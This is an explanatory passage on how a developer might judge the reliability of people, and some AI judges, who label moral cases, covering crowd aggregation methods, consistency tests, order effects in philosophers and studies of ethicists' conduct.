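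A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't, and that they start out thinking the two possibilities equally likely. Each person then treats their own hunch as evidence:

- Someone inclined to say yes thinks there is a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and so predicts that 78% of people will say yes.
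- Someone inclined to say no thinks there is only a 20% chance, and so predicts that 66% will.

When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 60% of people say yes, and on average they predict that about 73% will say yes. The correct answer, "no", gets 40% of the vote when people expected 27%, so it wins even though most people rejected it.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec introduced in 2004, uses the same two questions to reward honesty. It scores people's predictions for accuracy and each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share of the vote to its predicted share. In this example, "no" scores about 0.4 and "yes" about -0.2. Under the model's assumptions, people expect to score best by giving their real opinion. This would help a developer that suspected applicants of saying what it wanted to hear, though the applicants' honest answers could still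 be mistaken.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions with known answers, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia. It was particularly useful for expensive art, because people know that most works are cheap and so hesitate to give a high price. An art professional had about a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only about 10% of the time.

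The method also needs fewer questions than the others. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that cultural consensus models can't handle a single question, because they estimate each person's competence from many answers. But a small panel is a problem for this method too. If only ten people answered the Philadelphia question and the calculation's other assumptions held, the method would still choose the wrong answer about one time in six.

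Prelec and colleagues suggest using their method for claims that nobody can verify, such as disputes in law or history. A moral case might seem similar. An early abolitionist knew that most people disagreed with her, and many of her neighbours probably did not know how many abolitionists there were. Opposition to slavery could therefore have been "surprisingly popular", meaning more common than people predicted, while it was still a minority view.

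However, a small fanatical sect could produce the same pattern. If 5% of people believe that illness is a punishment for sin, and everyone else guesses that 1% do, the belief is more popular than people predicted. The method works for the Philadelphia question because the minority knows a fact that the majority doesn't. A moral minority may have noticed something important, or other people may just underestimate its size.

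The calculation also requires people to know how opinion would divide in each of two possible situations. We can imagine that more people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital. It is much harder to say how many people would approve of giving antibiotics to the man with dementia if this were permissible, and how many would if it weren't, with all other facts the same. An answer would have to assume that people's opinions respond to what is really permissible, which is the reliability the developer is trying to establish.

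Other researchers use people's predictions to identify good judges as well as good answers. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) do this for forecasters whose past performance is unknown in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*. In *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) propose using how well people predict others' predictions as a cue to their own accuracy. The developer should be wary of using this cue for moral judgment. The debating coach has spent years learning what audiences believe, so he might easily make the best predictions of the ten without being the best moral judge.

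### Moral labels and AI judges

In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied a version of Dawid and Skene's method to more than 250,000 labels from nearly 700 people, who had marked which moral values appeared in tweets, news and online comments. They then added language models as extra annotators. The models typically ranked among the best 25% of annotators. They missed about 19% of the moral content inferred by the method, while people missed 53%.

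This shows that the method can handle moral material on a large scale, but the annotators weren't judging what is right. They could correctly mark a post as an appeal to loyalty while thinking the loyalty was misplaced. Skorski and Landowska also had to build a weak starting assumption into their model, that annotators are right more often than wrong. The same assumption is used to choose between the two solutions in the three-judge case.

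*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the developer's problem. The researchers took 42,501 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and had several language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, score how acceptable each one was according to five moral theories. They then combined the scores with a procedure like Dawid and Skene's, which gave more weight to models whose scores fitted the emerging consensus. The researchers also adjusted outlying models to bring them closer to the consensus.

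They think such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and say they want "coherence over correctness". Their reliability scores therefore measure how closely a model agrees with the group. If only one model's judgments had reflected an important consideration, the procedure would have given that model less influence and might then have trained it to disregard that consideration.

Developers also use language models to judge other models' work, and researchers can often check these judges against known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges made such similar mistakes that together they gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on one test of language understanding (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly better on another (89.5% against 88.7%). Choosing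 one judge from each family of models didn't make the judges independent, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different families.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes such dependence to shared training data, model families and later training. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem of shared schooling by replacing its ten applicants with ten AI systems. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence directly, so that two judges who tend to err together don't count as two independent sources of evidence. But the model still has to distinguish shared mistakes from shared knowledge, which researchers can check if they know the correct answers.

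### One correct answer for each case

All of these methods assume that each question has one correct answer, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

| Method | What it takes the correct answer to be |
|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | A hidden true category for each case |
| Cultural consensus theory | The answer in one key that everybody in a culture shares |
| Decision similarity (Kurvers and colleagues) | Whichever of two options is true |
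| Surprisingly popular answers | The option that is true in the actual world, or the best one given the respondents' evidence |

A moral case may not have a single correct label. Reasonable people may disagree about the man with dementia because the considerations are evenly balanced, even if some arguments about him are clearly better than others. Dawid and Skene's method could then assign a 50% probability to "permissible". The developer would get the same figure if the case had a definite answer but the applicants' labels provided no evidence about it. The developer would have to look at the applicants' reasons to tell the difference.

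The applicants might also have different moral outlooks. Suppose most of them share one, and the rabbi has another that gives different labels in 60 of the 200 cases. If he applies his outlook perfectly, he will match the labels the majority's outlook gives in 140 cases, and the method will rate him at 70%. Someone who shared the majority's outlook but applied it carelessly could get the same rating.

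Romney and colleagues offer a partial test for this. If one shared answer key explains the pattern of agreement, a single factor should account for much more of the pattern than any other. In their general knowledge test, the largest factor was more than five times as large as the next. If the developer found two large factors instead, it would have reason to think its applicants belonged to two camps. But one large factor wouldn't show that the shared key was correct, since a group that shared a prejudice could produce one too.

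Moral disagreement may be too complicated to describe as two camps. *Scruples* (2020) asked 1,000 people about the same 20 dilemmas and tried to explain their answers by a few underlying traits, but much of the variation remained unexplained. This may be partly because the dilemmas paired unrelated actions at random, so people had to make some odd comparisons.

The developer can still use the agreement rates to decide whose labels to examine. If an applicant agrees with each of the others on only about half the cases, he may be guessing, or he may see something they don't. The staff could ask him to explain ten of his unusual labels. Someone who had been guessing would probably struggle, whereas Bentham, for example, could have explained at length why he disagreed with his contemporaries about animals.

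## Is consistency a sign of moral competence?

The developer can also compare an applicant's labels with one another. If the retired judge calls an act permissible on Monday and impermissible on Friday without learning anything new about it, one of his labels must be wrong. The staff can know this without an answer key or an opinion of their own about the case, but they still can't tell which label is wrong.

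### Four kinds of consistency

A person can be consistent in at least four ways:

- by giving the same verdict when the same case comes up again;
- by giving the same verdict when only something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the case or its place in a list;
- by ranking cases without contradiction, so that if lying is worse than gossiping and gossiping is worse than boasting, lying is worse than boasting;
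- by holding principles that fit her verdicts.

The easiest kind of consistency to test is whether an applicant labels a repeated case the same way, but she can pass by remembering her earlier label, so the developer would have to wait several weeks or disguise the repeated cases. People with a lasting bias will also pass. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that expert knowledge of the free will debate didn't remove the influence of extraversion on judgments about freedom and responsibility. Extraversion changes little from month to month, so an expert whose opinion depends on it will probably give the same answer every time.

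To test whether verdicts stay the same under irrelevant changes, the developer has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that can itself be a moral question. Nobody would object to changing the name of the man with dementia. But if the developer made him the applicant's father, some people would say that family ties affect what she may do, so a different verdict wouldn't show a mistake. The developer should use only changes that people with very different moral views would accept as irrelevant.

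An applicant's comparisons are contradictory if they form a circle, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Ten cases form 120 groups of three, and an applicant who compared the cases two at a time by tossing a coin would produce a circle in about 30 of them. Each circle contains at least one mistake, unless Larry Temkin and a few other philosophers are right that "worse than" can be circular. But an applicant who ranked the cases alphabetically would produce no circles, and neither would one who ranked them in exactly the wrong order.

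Researchers who study decisions often ask for numbers as well. *A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2018) reviews ways to measure how badly a person's comparisons conflict. If the ethics consultant gives a patient's earlier wishes twice the weight of his present comfort, and his comfort three times the weight of the cost, she should give his wishes six times the weight of the cost. If she says four times, at least one of her three figures is wrong. Answering six would make her figures consistent, but all three could still be wrong.

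### What a reversal proves

Suppose an applicant labels 100 pairs of cases, where the two cases in each pair differ only in irrelevant ways and so have the same correct label. She gives opposite labels in 20 of the pairs, so she is right once and wrong once in each of those. In each of the other 80 pairs, she is either right twice or wrong twice. She therefore gets between 20 and 180 of the 200 labels right, so her accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

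In general, if she reverses her verdict on a fraction *r* of equivalent pairs, then

*r*/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − *r*/2.

The developer can use the upper limit to disqualify people. If it wants judges who are right at least 85% of the time, it can reject anyone who reverses on more than 30% of pairs, whatever the correct labels are. But it should allow for luck, because an applicant who reverses on 10 of 50 pairs might have a long-run reversal rate anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

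The formula can't certify anyone, because an applicant who never reverses could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%. A consistency test can even rank the worse judge higher. Suppose the economist consistently applies a mistaken view that makes him mislabel 30% of cases. The nurse has no such view, but she mislabels 10% of cases at random, from tiredness or misreading. He never reverses, and she reverses on about 18% of pairs, although she is right 90% of the time and he is right only 70% of the time.

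The nurse's mistakes are also easier to fix. If her mistakes on different days are unrelated, the developer could ask her about each case on three different days and take the majority answer, which would be right about 97% of the time. Asking the economist three times would change nothing. Moderate inconsistency is therefore a poor reason to reject someone who is otherwise promising, if the developer can ask them again.

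### Hare's consistent fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that anyone who says an act ought to be done is committed to saying the same about every relevantly similar situation, including those in which he would be the victim. This consistency requirement rules out many terrible views. A slave owner who thinks it right to own slaves but wouldn't accept being owned if he had been born into slavery has to find a relevant difference or change his mind.

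Hare then imagined a Nazi who believes that Jews ought to be killed, and who learns that his own parents were Jewish. Most people would abandon the belief, but a fanatic could ask to be killed with his family. Hare admitted that he couldn't show such a person to be inconsistent, though he expected very few people to be like this.

The fanatic would do very well on the developer's tests. He gives the same verdict every time, however the question is worded, and his verdicts match his principle exactly. A less committed Nazi who wanted to spare a neighbour he liked would do worse because of that exception, even though it is the only thing he gets right.

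In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare argued that someone who fully imagined what the victims would suffer would come to want their suffering prevented as strongly as they do. The fanatic could then keep his view only if his desire to see them dead outweighed all their desires to live. This reply is stronger, but besides consistency it requires the fanatic to decide what is right by adding up everyone's desires, which he would refuse to do, as would many decent people who aren't utilitarians.

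### The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index

Someone can be perfectly consistent by giving every case the same label. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore looked for a measure that would also require a judge to tell cases apart. *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003) argues that an expert must both respond differently to different cases and respond similarly to similar ones. It combines the two requirements in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index:

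CWS = discrimination / inconsistency.

We can measure discrimination by how much a person's average ratings vary from case to case, and inconsistency by how much her ratings of the same case vary. Suppose three applicants rate how wrong four acts are on a scale from 0 to 10, and again a month later. The table gives both ratings. To get the index, we divide the variance of an applicant's four averages by the variance of her two ratings of each act, averaged over the four acts.

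| Applicant | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 | Act 4 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 1, 3 | 4, 4 | 6, 8 | 9, 9 | 9.7 |
| Economist | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 5, 5 | 0.5 |
| Debating coach | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 10, 9 | 132.5 |

The economist hardly ever changes his ratings, but he gets a low score because he rates all the acts alike. The coach gets by far the highest score. But suppose he hasn't thought about the acts at all, and rates each one by the length of its description. The descriptions are the same length a month later, so he can apply this rule almost perfectly and get a high score on the index.

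The index is meant for fields with no answer key. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* used it to reanalyze three earlier studies of experts, including auditors. The index probably works best where the cases differ mainly in ways that matter. Moral cases also differ in many ways that people notice but may not matter, such as how disgusting an act is or whether the victim is likeable. The retired judge might rate acts by whether they are illegal. Unlike the coach's rule, his rule would often give sensible results, so the staff might never notice he was using it.

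If the staff suspect that the coach is following a particular rule, they can test for it. For example, they could double the length of a case without adding anything important and see whether the coach's rating goes up. But they can test only for rules they think of, and only if they are sure the feature the rule depends on is irrelevant.

### Order and wording effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, ran this kind of test on professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. They gave participants pairs of moral scenarios and varied which scenario came first. One pair was based on the trolley problem. In one scenario, someone can stop a runaway boxcar by pushing a man in front of it, and in the other, someone can switch the boxcar to a side track.

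When philosophers read about pushing the man first, 73% rated pushing and switching as equally good or bad, compared with only 54% when they read about switching first. The difference was about the same among other academics (71% and 55%) and non-academics (68% and 53%). Most people disapprove of pushing in either order, but their opinion of switching is less settled, and they tend to condemn it if they have just condemned pushing.

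The philosophers then said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. The doctrine is a well-known explanation of why pushing might be worse than switching. Schwitzgebel's blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62% of those who saw switching first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw pushing first. With a second pair of scenarios arranged to strengthen the order effect, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among philosophy PhDs who specialized or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Some philosophers had apparently chosen a principle to fit verdicts that the order of the scenarios had influenced.

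*Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether philosophers do better when they know the subject well or think harder. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of them had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first boxcar scenario, compared with 49 for the others, but the order of the scenarios affected them just as much.

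Expertise didn't reduce the order effect either. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two boxcar scenarios equally when switching came first and 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose only from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these scenarios were no less affected than the rest.

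The study also tested the effect of wording. In one problem, an unusual disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read a version that described the same outcomes by how many people would die. Others read equivalent versions about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first problem they read mentioned deaths, but only 32% did when it mentioned lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

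If one of the two programmes is right, philosophers chose it either 55.5% or 44.5% of the time on average across the two wordings, which is close to chance. However, each programme saves 200 people on average, so a philosopher who considers them equally good makes no moral mistake if the wording influences her choice. The psychologist David Mandel has also suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second problem people read, but participants' second answers moved towards their first ones.

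The boxcar results are harder to excuse, because participants could give both acts the same rating. But one of the 2012 results didn't replicate. In the larger study, the order of the scenarios made no detectable difference to how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect (59% in one order, 62% in the other). Few of the participants answered under the original conditions, so the effect may still exist, but the developer shouldn't assume that the order of its cases will change an applicant's principles.

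Another early result looks even weaker. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) asked whether people judge themselves and others by the same standard. In one story, soldiers are about to kill twenty villagers, but their captain offers a visitor the chance to shoot one and save the other nineteen. Among 62 philosophers at a conference, 36% thought the visitor was obliged to shoot when the story called the visitor "you", but 9% thought so when it called him Jim. Forty undergraduates showed the opposite pattern, with 19% for "you" and 53% for Jim. A separate group of 49 philosophers were also more likely to think it permissible to turn a trolley themselves (89%) than for a man named John to do it (64%).

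The philosophers might have had a reason to treat themselves differently, such as trusting their own motives more than a stranger's. Tobia and colleagues reply that someone would have to show both that philosophers believe their own motives are more trustworthy and that they are right. More seriously, the groups were small and the result hasn't held up. Horvath and Wiegmann (2022; described on Daily Nous) looked for the same effect with many more people and concluded that it probably doesn't exist in either group.

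They also tested four other effects of framing on expert moral philosophers and laypeople. Taken together, the changes influenced both groups. They influenced laypeople somewhat more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only the disease problem clearly affected the philosophers on its own. Laypeople were also affected by a story about Carl, who can draw a shark away from five swimmers towards a fisherman. They agreed more that he should do it when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. Wiegmann acknowledged that this result wouldn't survive a correction for the number of effects tested, though he would bet that it's real.

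These studies are good evidence that philosophical training doesn't stop the order and wording of cases from affecting people's judgments. They don't show that philosophers are less consistent than other people, or that these effects are equally strong on every kind of case. Most of the other applicants are well educated too, so the developer has no reason to expect the two philosophers to be either more or less consistent than the rest.

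The results also matter for how the developer presents its cases. If all ten applicants read about pushing before they read about switching, the order may lead several of them to the same label. The staff would then see agreement caused by the order they chose. Giving each applicant the cases in a different order prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

### Rini's objection

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini argues that the early experiments compared people doing different tasks. An undergraduate who reads about the trolley problem for the first time has to work out what she thinks. An ethicist has probably taught the problem for years, so she would naturally remember her opinion and report it. The order of the scenarios can't affect an opinion she formed long ago. Yet it did affect some philosophers' answers, and Rini thinks we need to know why before we can conclude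 anything about their expertise.

Some philosophers may never have made up their minds about the trolley problem, or may have known that their reactions to it were unstable. This instability would do little harm to moral philosophy if they don't base their theories on such reactions. Rini distinguishes having better intuitions than other people from making better use of them. A philosopher's first reaction to a case could be as easily influenced as anyone else's, but she could be better at recognizing which of her reactions to discard.

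She also points out that the changes didn't affect everybody. She subtracts one group's percentage from the other's to estimate that 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists in the 2012 study would have answered the question about double effect differently if they had seen the scenarios in the other order. These figures are minimums, because people whose answers would change in opposite directions cancel each other out. But Rini is right that many philosophers may not have been affected. The developer can't tell from the averages whether its own two philosophers are among them, so it would have to test each applicant separately.

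The 2015 study partly answers Rini. In it, 40% of the philosophers said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and double effect, but the order of the cases affected them as much as it affected the others. Philosophers may be reluctant to admit that their professional opinions are unstable, so their answers may be unreliable. But if they can't or won't say which of their opinions are stable, it is harder to believe that they know which ones to discard.

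Kauppinen also defends how philosophers use thought experiments in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys*. He argues that their expertise depends on considering scenarios in the right context, which an online questionnaire doesn't supply. Philosophers usually discuss a case over many pages, compare it with similar cases, and then submit their verdict to criticism. If their skill lies in this process, their first reactions could be no better than other people's, even if their published views are much better.

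This defence doesn't help the developer if it wants quick labels for unfamiliar cases. Rini draws on John Rawls, who in 1951 described the "considered judgments" that a moral theory should start from. They concern cases that aren't especially difficult and are likely to come up in ordinary life. The person making them feels certain and doesn't change their mind over time. Many of the developer's 200 cases would fail these conditions by design, so the labels may resemble the reactions in the experiments more than the opinions in philosophers' books.

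The developer could ask each applicant to mark the labels she feels sure about, then repeat 50 disguised cases a few weeks later. If nearly all the labels the nurse reverses are ones she was unsure about, she can tell which of her opinions are stable, and the developer could use only the labels she is sure of. If she reverses both kinds of label equally often, the developer should ignore her confidence.

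### Does coherence support a moral view?

The remaining kind of consistency, a fit between principles and judgments, is central to the work of many philosophers, who try to reach what Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They start with their considered judgments and look for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, they revise whichever seems less secure, and continue until everything fits.

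A conflict between beliefs is useful because it shows that at least one of them has to change. For example, nobody can consistently accept both the daughter's argument for treatment and the authority of documents like the one her father signed. It is less clear that coherence is evidence of truth, since a novel can be perfectly coherent. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that if we have no independent reason to believe our initial judgments, making them coherent only rearranges our prejudices.

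Defenders of coherence can compare a person's judgments to witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. But coherence among judgments, like agreement among experts, supports a principle only if each judgment had some tendency to be right and they didn't all come from the same prejudice.

Reflective equilibrium also makes our moral judgments less independent, because it allows us to revise them. Suppose a utilitarian starts out thinking it wrong to push the man in front of the boxcar, then gives up this judgment because it conflicts with her theory. Her new judgment fits the theory, but it isn't further evidence for it. The judgments she left alone could still be evidence.

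For a similar reason, it matters whether someone states a principle before or after labeling cases. Suppose the ethics consultant labels ten cases and then states a principle that fits all ten. If labels and principle were unrelated, one principle chosen in advance would fit all ten about once in 1,000 tries. But if she could search through 100 unrelated principles after labeling the cases, at least one would fit about 9% of the time. A good fit, like an impressive argument, is therefore weaker evidence from a philosopher than from a nurse, because the philosopher has more principles to choose from.

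The developer can avoid this problem by asking for principles first. The consultant writes down how she decides cases about advance refusals of treatment, and another person uses what she wrote to predict her labels on 20 new cases. If the predictions are right 18 times, she probably does judge by something like her stated principle. If they are right only 11 times, the principle doesn't explain her labels, and the developer shouldn't use it to predict what she would say about other cases. Even 20 correct predictions wouldn't show that her principle is a good one, because Hare's fanatic would be just as predictable.

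### When changing one's mind looks like inconsistency

Anyone who learns from an argument will contradict something she said before. Suppose the aid worker is right about 140 of the 200 cases. She spends a week discussing them with the other applicants and changes 30 of her labels, correcting 25 mistakes and making five new ones, so she is now right about 160 cases. A test that counted every change as a reversal would give her a reversal rate of 15%, while the coach, who ignored the discussion, would have a rate of zero. Rejecting her for this would penalize her for being open to criticism, which is supposed to improve moral judgment.

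Some order effects might also be a form of learning. Someone who first reads the case about pushing the man may then notice that flipping the switch also kills a person who was in no danger. This could explain why an undergraduate's opinion changes. It is a poor explanation for most of the philosophers in the 2015 study, because 77% of them said they already knew about trolley problems and can't have had much left to learn about them in a minute.

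The developer can separate the two kinds of change by repeating some cases before the applicants have discussed anything. Any reversals at this stage aren't responses to other people's arguments. After the discussion, the developer can ask applicants to label the cases again and explain any changes. If the nurse's remark about the man's terror of needles persuades the aid worker that the doctors may not treat him, she should also reconsider other cases in which a patient is terrified, but not those in which the patient is calm.

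An applicant who just agrees with whoever spoke last will usually change only his verdict on the case under discussion. The staff can detect this by having one person argue for treatment and then another argue against it, and reversing the order for a similar case. If he sides with the second speaker both times, he hasn't been learning from the arguments. The aid worker might change her mind twice during the same exercise and still reach the same verdict in both cases.

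## What do an ethicist's conduct and interests reveal?

An applicant could give 200 perfectly consistent labels and ignore all of them in her own life. Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that such a person wouldn't be a moral expert. On the traditional account, an expert reliably gives correct moral advice and can justify it. Cholbi thought an expert must also be motivated to follow her own advice. Many people would probably agree, since Schmittat and Burgmer found that laypeople associate moral experts with a virtuous character.

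Cholbi didn't think this requirement would help a novice find an expert. A novice may be able to see that someone follows her own advice, but a sincere fanatic does that too. The developer doesn't need to settle what "expert" means, because correct labels are as useful from a complete cynic as from a saint. The developer should look at conduct only if it is evidence of how good the labels are.

### Knowledge and willpower

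Suppose one of the philosophers publishes an argument that eating meat is wrong, then orders a cheeseburger for lunch, as in an example of Eric Schwitzgebel's. She may believe her conclusion but lack the willpower to act on it, in which case her judgment could be as good as a vegetarian's. The German philosopher Max Scheler, whose private life caused a scandal, reportedly defended himself by saying that a signpost doesn't walk in the direction it points. But the philosopher who ordered the cheeseburger may instead have written the article because the argument was clever, without believing it, and then the developer should ask her which label she really accepts.

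Eating a burger can count in favour of an ethicist who argues that eating meat is wrong, because her liking for meat gave her a motive to decide that it was fine. A colleague who eats meat and defends it acts consistently, but he may have chosen his view to suit his diet. Some people change their behaviour to fit their judgments and others do the reverse, and an observer usually can't tell which has happened.

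Conduct is better evidence of honesty than of insight. If a retired judge once took bribes, he might take them for his labels too, even if he understands justice well. If an aid worker spent twenty years turning down better-paid jobs to stay with refugees, she probably means what she says about our duties to strangers, but she could still be mistaken about them.

### Starting from admired people

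Philosophers known as exemplarists give admirable people a much larger role. Linda Zagzebski's *Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2017) explains goodness by reference to people we admire on reflection. She thinks we can point to good people before we know what makes them good, just as people could point to water long before they knew its chemical composition.

Arridge (2025), in *Virtue, Reasons, And Moral Methodology*, applies a similar idea to whose judgments philosophers should trust. Philosophers usually test moral theories against their own intuitions. Arridge argues that vice makes intuitions less reliable, so philosophers should begin by asking moral exemplars what they think. In many other fields, experts have more reliable intuitions than novices, and Arridge sees no good reason to treat ethics as an exception. Exemplars are likely to be outside philosophy departments, since studying ethics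 doesn't make people good. On this view, the developer might do best to hire the aid worker.

We can identify the best chess players by their wins before we test their intuitions, but to call someone a moral exemplar, we have to judge that she acts well, which is already a moral judgment. A selector who thinks it wrong to help people cross borders illegally won't admire an aid worker who does so. He will admire someone else and get different advice. Arridge argues that exemplars are easier to identify than some philosophers suppose, but a selector with bad values could find it just as easy to pick the wrong people. Comparing exemplars to water doesn't help, because chemists can test whether a liquid is water, but nobody has an independent test of whether a person is good.

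This circularity matters less when people who disagree about a great deal still admire the same person. Supporters and opponents of abortion can both admire someone who risked her life to hide Jewish families from the Nazis. She may have noticed something her neighbours missed, or she may have known no more than they did but been braver. Either way, the developer learns little about how well she would judge tax avoidance.

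An exemplar's opinions can also be hard to turn into labels. Arridge points out that heroes often believe they were required to do what they did, while most people think such sacrifices are optional. Arridge proposes that both are right, because morality demands more of better people. If so, the aid worker may be right that she must enter a burning building to save a stranger, but the developer would be wrong to use her answer as the label for everyone.

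### How ethics professors behave

In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review 18 measures that compare ethicists with other philosophers and sometimes with professors in other subjects. They used surveys for some measures and records or direct observation for the rest. For instance, they sent professors emails that seemed to come from students and counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences. The table gives six of the results.

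| Behaviour | Evidence | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed library books missing or over a year overdue | Library catalogues | 8.5% | 5.7% | – |
| Votes per year | State records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replies to student emails | Test emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Paying conference fees | Conference records | 74% | 76% | – |
| Giving at least 3% of income to charity | Self-report | 66% | 42% | 63% |
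| Eating mammal meat at the last evening meal | Self-report | 37% | 33% | 45% |

The book figures compare ethics books with other philosophy books, so some borrowers may not have been ethicists. Ethicists clearly did worse only on this measure, and 15 of the 18 measures showed no statistically significant difference. Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of the measures and counted a breach of the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers.

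Some of these norms are controversial, and the researchers chose behaviours that were convenient to count. They didn't measure how gently people speak to their children, for example. They also mention that all the research at the time came from their own group.

*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) describes in detail the 2009 survey that produced the answers about charity and meat. The respondents were 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects, all from universities in five American states. Among ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 27% of the ethicists who rated it as bad had eaten some at their last evening meal. The philosopher with the cheeseburger is therefore not an isolated case, though some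 of these ethicists may have thought that eating meat was bad but permissible.

The researchers also checked some of the answers against what people had done. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three test messages, only 31% had replied to all three. Some respondents later explained that they had meant emails from students whose names they recognized. Among ethicists who weren't on the American Philosophical Association's membership list, 44% claimed to be paying members. But of the respondents who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election and whose records the researchers could find, nearly all had voted. Ethicists showed no sign of being more honest than other philosophers. A developer that asks applicants about their conduct should therefore expect some of them to overstate how well they behave.

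Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a replication by Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner, who surveyed 417 German-speaking professors from the same three groups. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues. The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned more strongly and reported eating less. About 30% of the German-speaking ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, close to the 27% in the American survey. Studying ethics may have changed what they ate, or people who already avoided meat may have been more likely to become ethicists. The study relied on self-reports, so it may share the earlier survey's weaknesses.

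### What equal behaviour leaves open

Schwitzgebel and Rust describe several ways philosophical reflection could be related to conduct, and these possibilities have different implications for ethicists' judgment. The results alone therefore don't show that ethicists know no more about right and wrong than other professors do.

| Effect of reflection | Ethicists' behaviour | Ethicists' moral judgment |
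|---|---|---|
| It uncovers moral truths and improves conduct | Better | Better |
| It changes neither opinions nor conduct | Same | Same |
| It supplies excuses for what people would do anyway | Same | Possibly worse |
| It supplies excuses that free people to act badly | Worse | Possibly worse |
| It uncovers moral truths without changing conduct | Same | Better |

If ethicists behave like everyone else, their moral judgment could still be better, worse or the same. If their reflection mainly supplied excuses, their opinions should match their conduct unusually well. Overall they did not, as the correlation between opinion and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. This counts somewhat against the idea that ethicists mostly make excuses, but it doesn't show whether they have discovered anything.

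The averages are even less informative about individuals. Two groups could each break a norm 21% of the time even if everyone in one group broke it equally often, while half of the other group broke it 2% of the time and half 40%. For voting, at least, the ethicists' average didn't hide a split of this kind, because their voting rates varied about as much as other professors' did. But some ethicists still voted often and others rarely.

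The developer therefore shouldn't infer from a philosopher's job that she behaves better than the economist, but it can still learn about her conduct from people who know her. These studies don't show whether the better-behaved members of a group are also better judges of moral questions. Testing that would have required scoring each person's moral judgments, and the researchers, like the developer, had no agreed correct answers to score them against.

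### Payment and other interests

Goldman advises novices to ask whether an expert's interests could explain her opinion. He cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. This gap gives readers a reason to suspect the company-funded analyses even if they can't tell whether any particular drug was worth its price. The gap may also have arisen because the companies funded research on better drugs.

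Martin Hoffmann objected in 2012 that novices can't use this criterion in ethics. A person's self-interest may be a legitimate part of a moral judgment or may distort it, and a novice needs moral knowledge to tell which. Slavery shows why the objection is strong. Slave owners had a strong interest in keeping slavery, but enslaved people had an even stronger interest in ending it. A novice who ignored everyone with an interest in the outcome would have ignored Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became a leading abolitionist. We now think that his interest in freedom was a good reason to oppose slavery and that the owners' profits were a bad reason to support it. But that is a moral judgment that many of the owners would have rejected.

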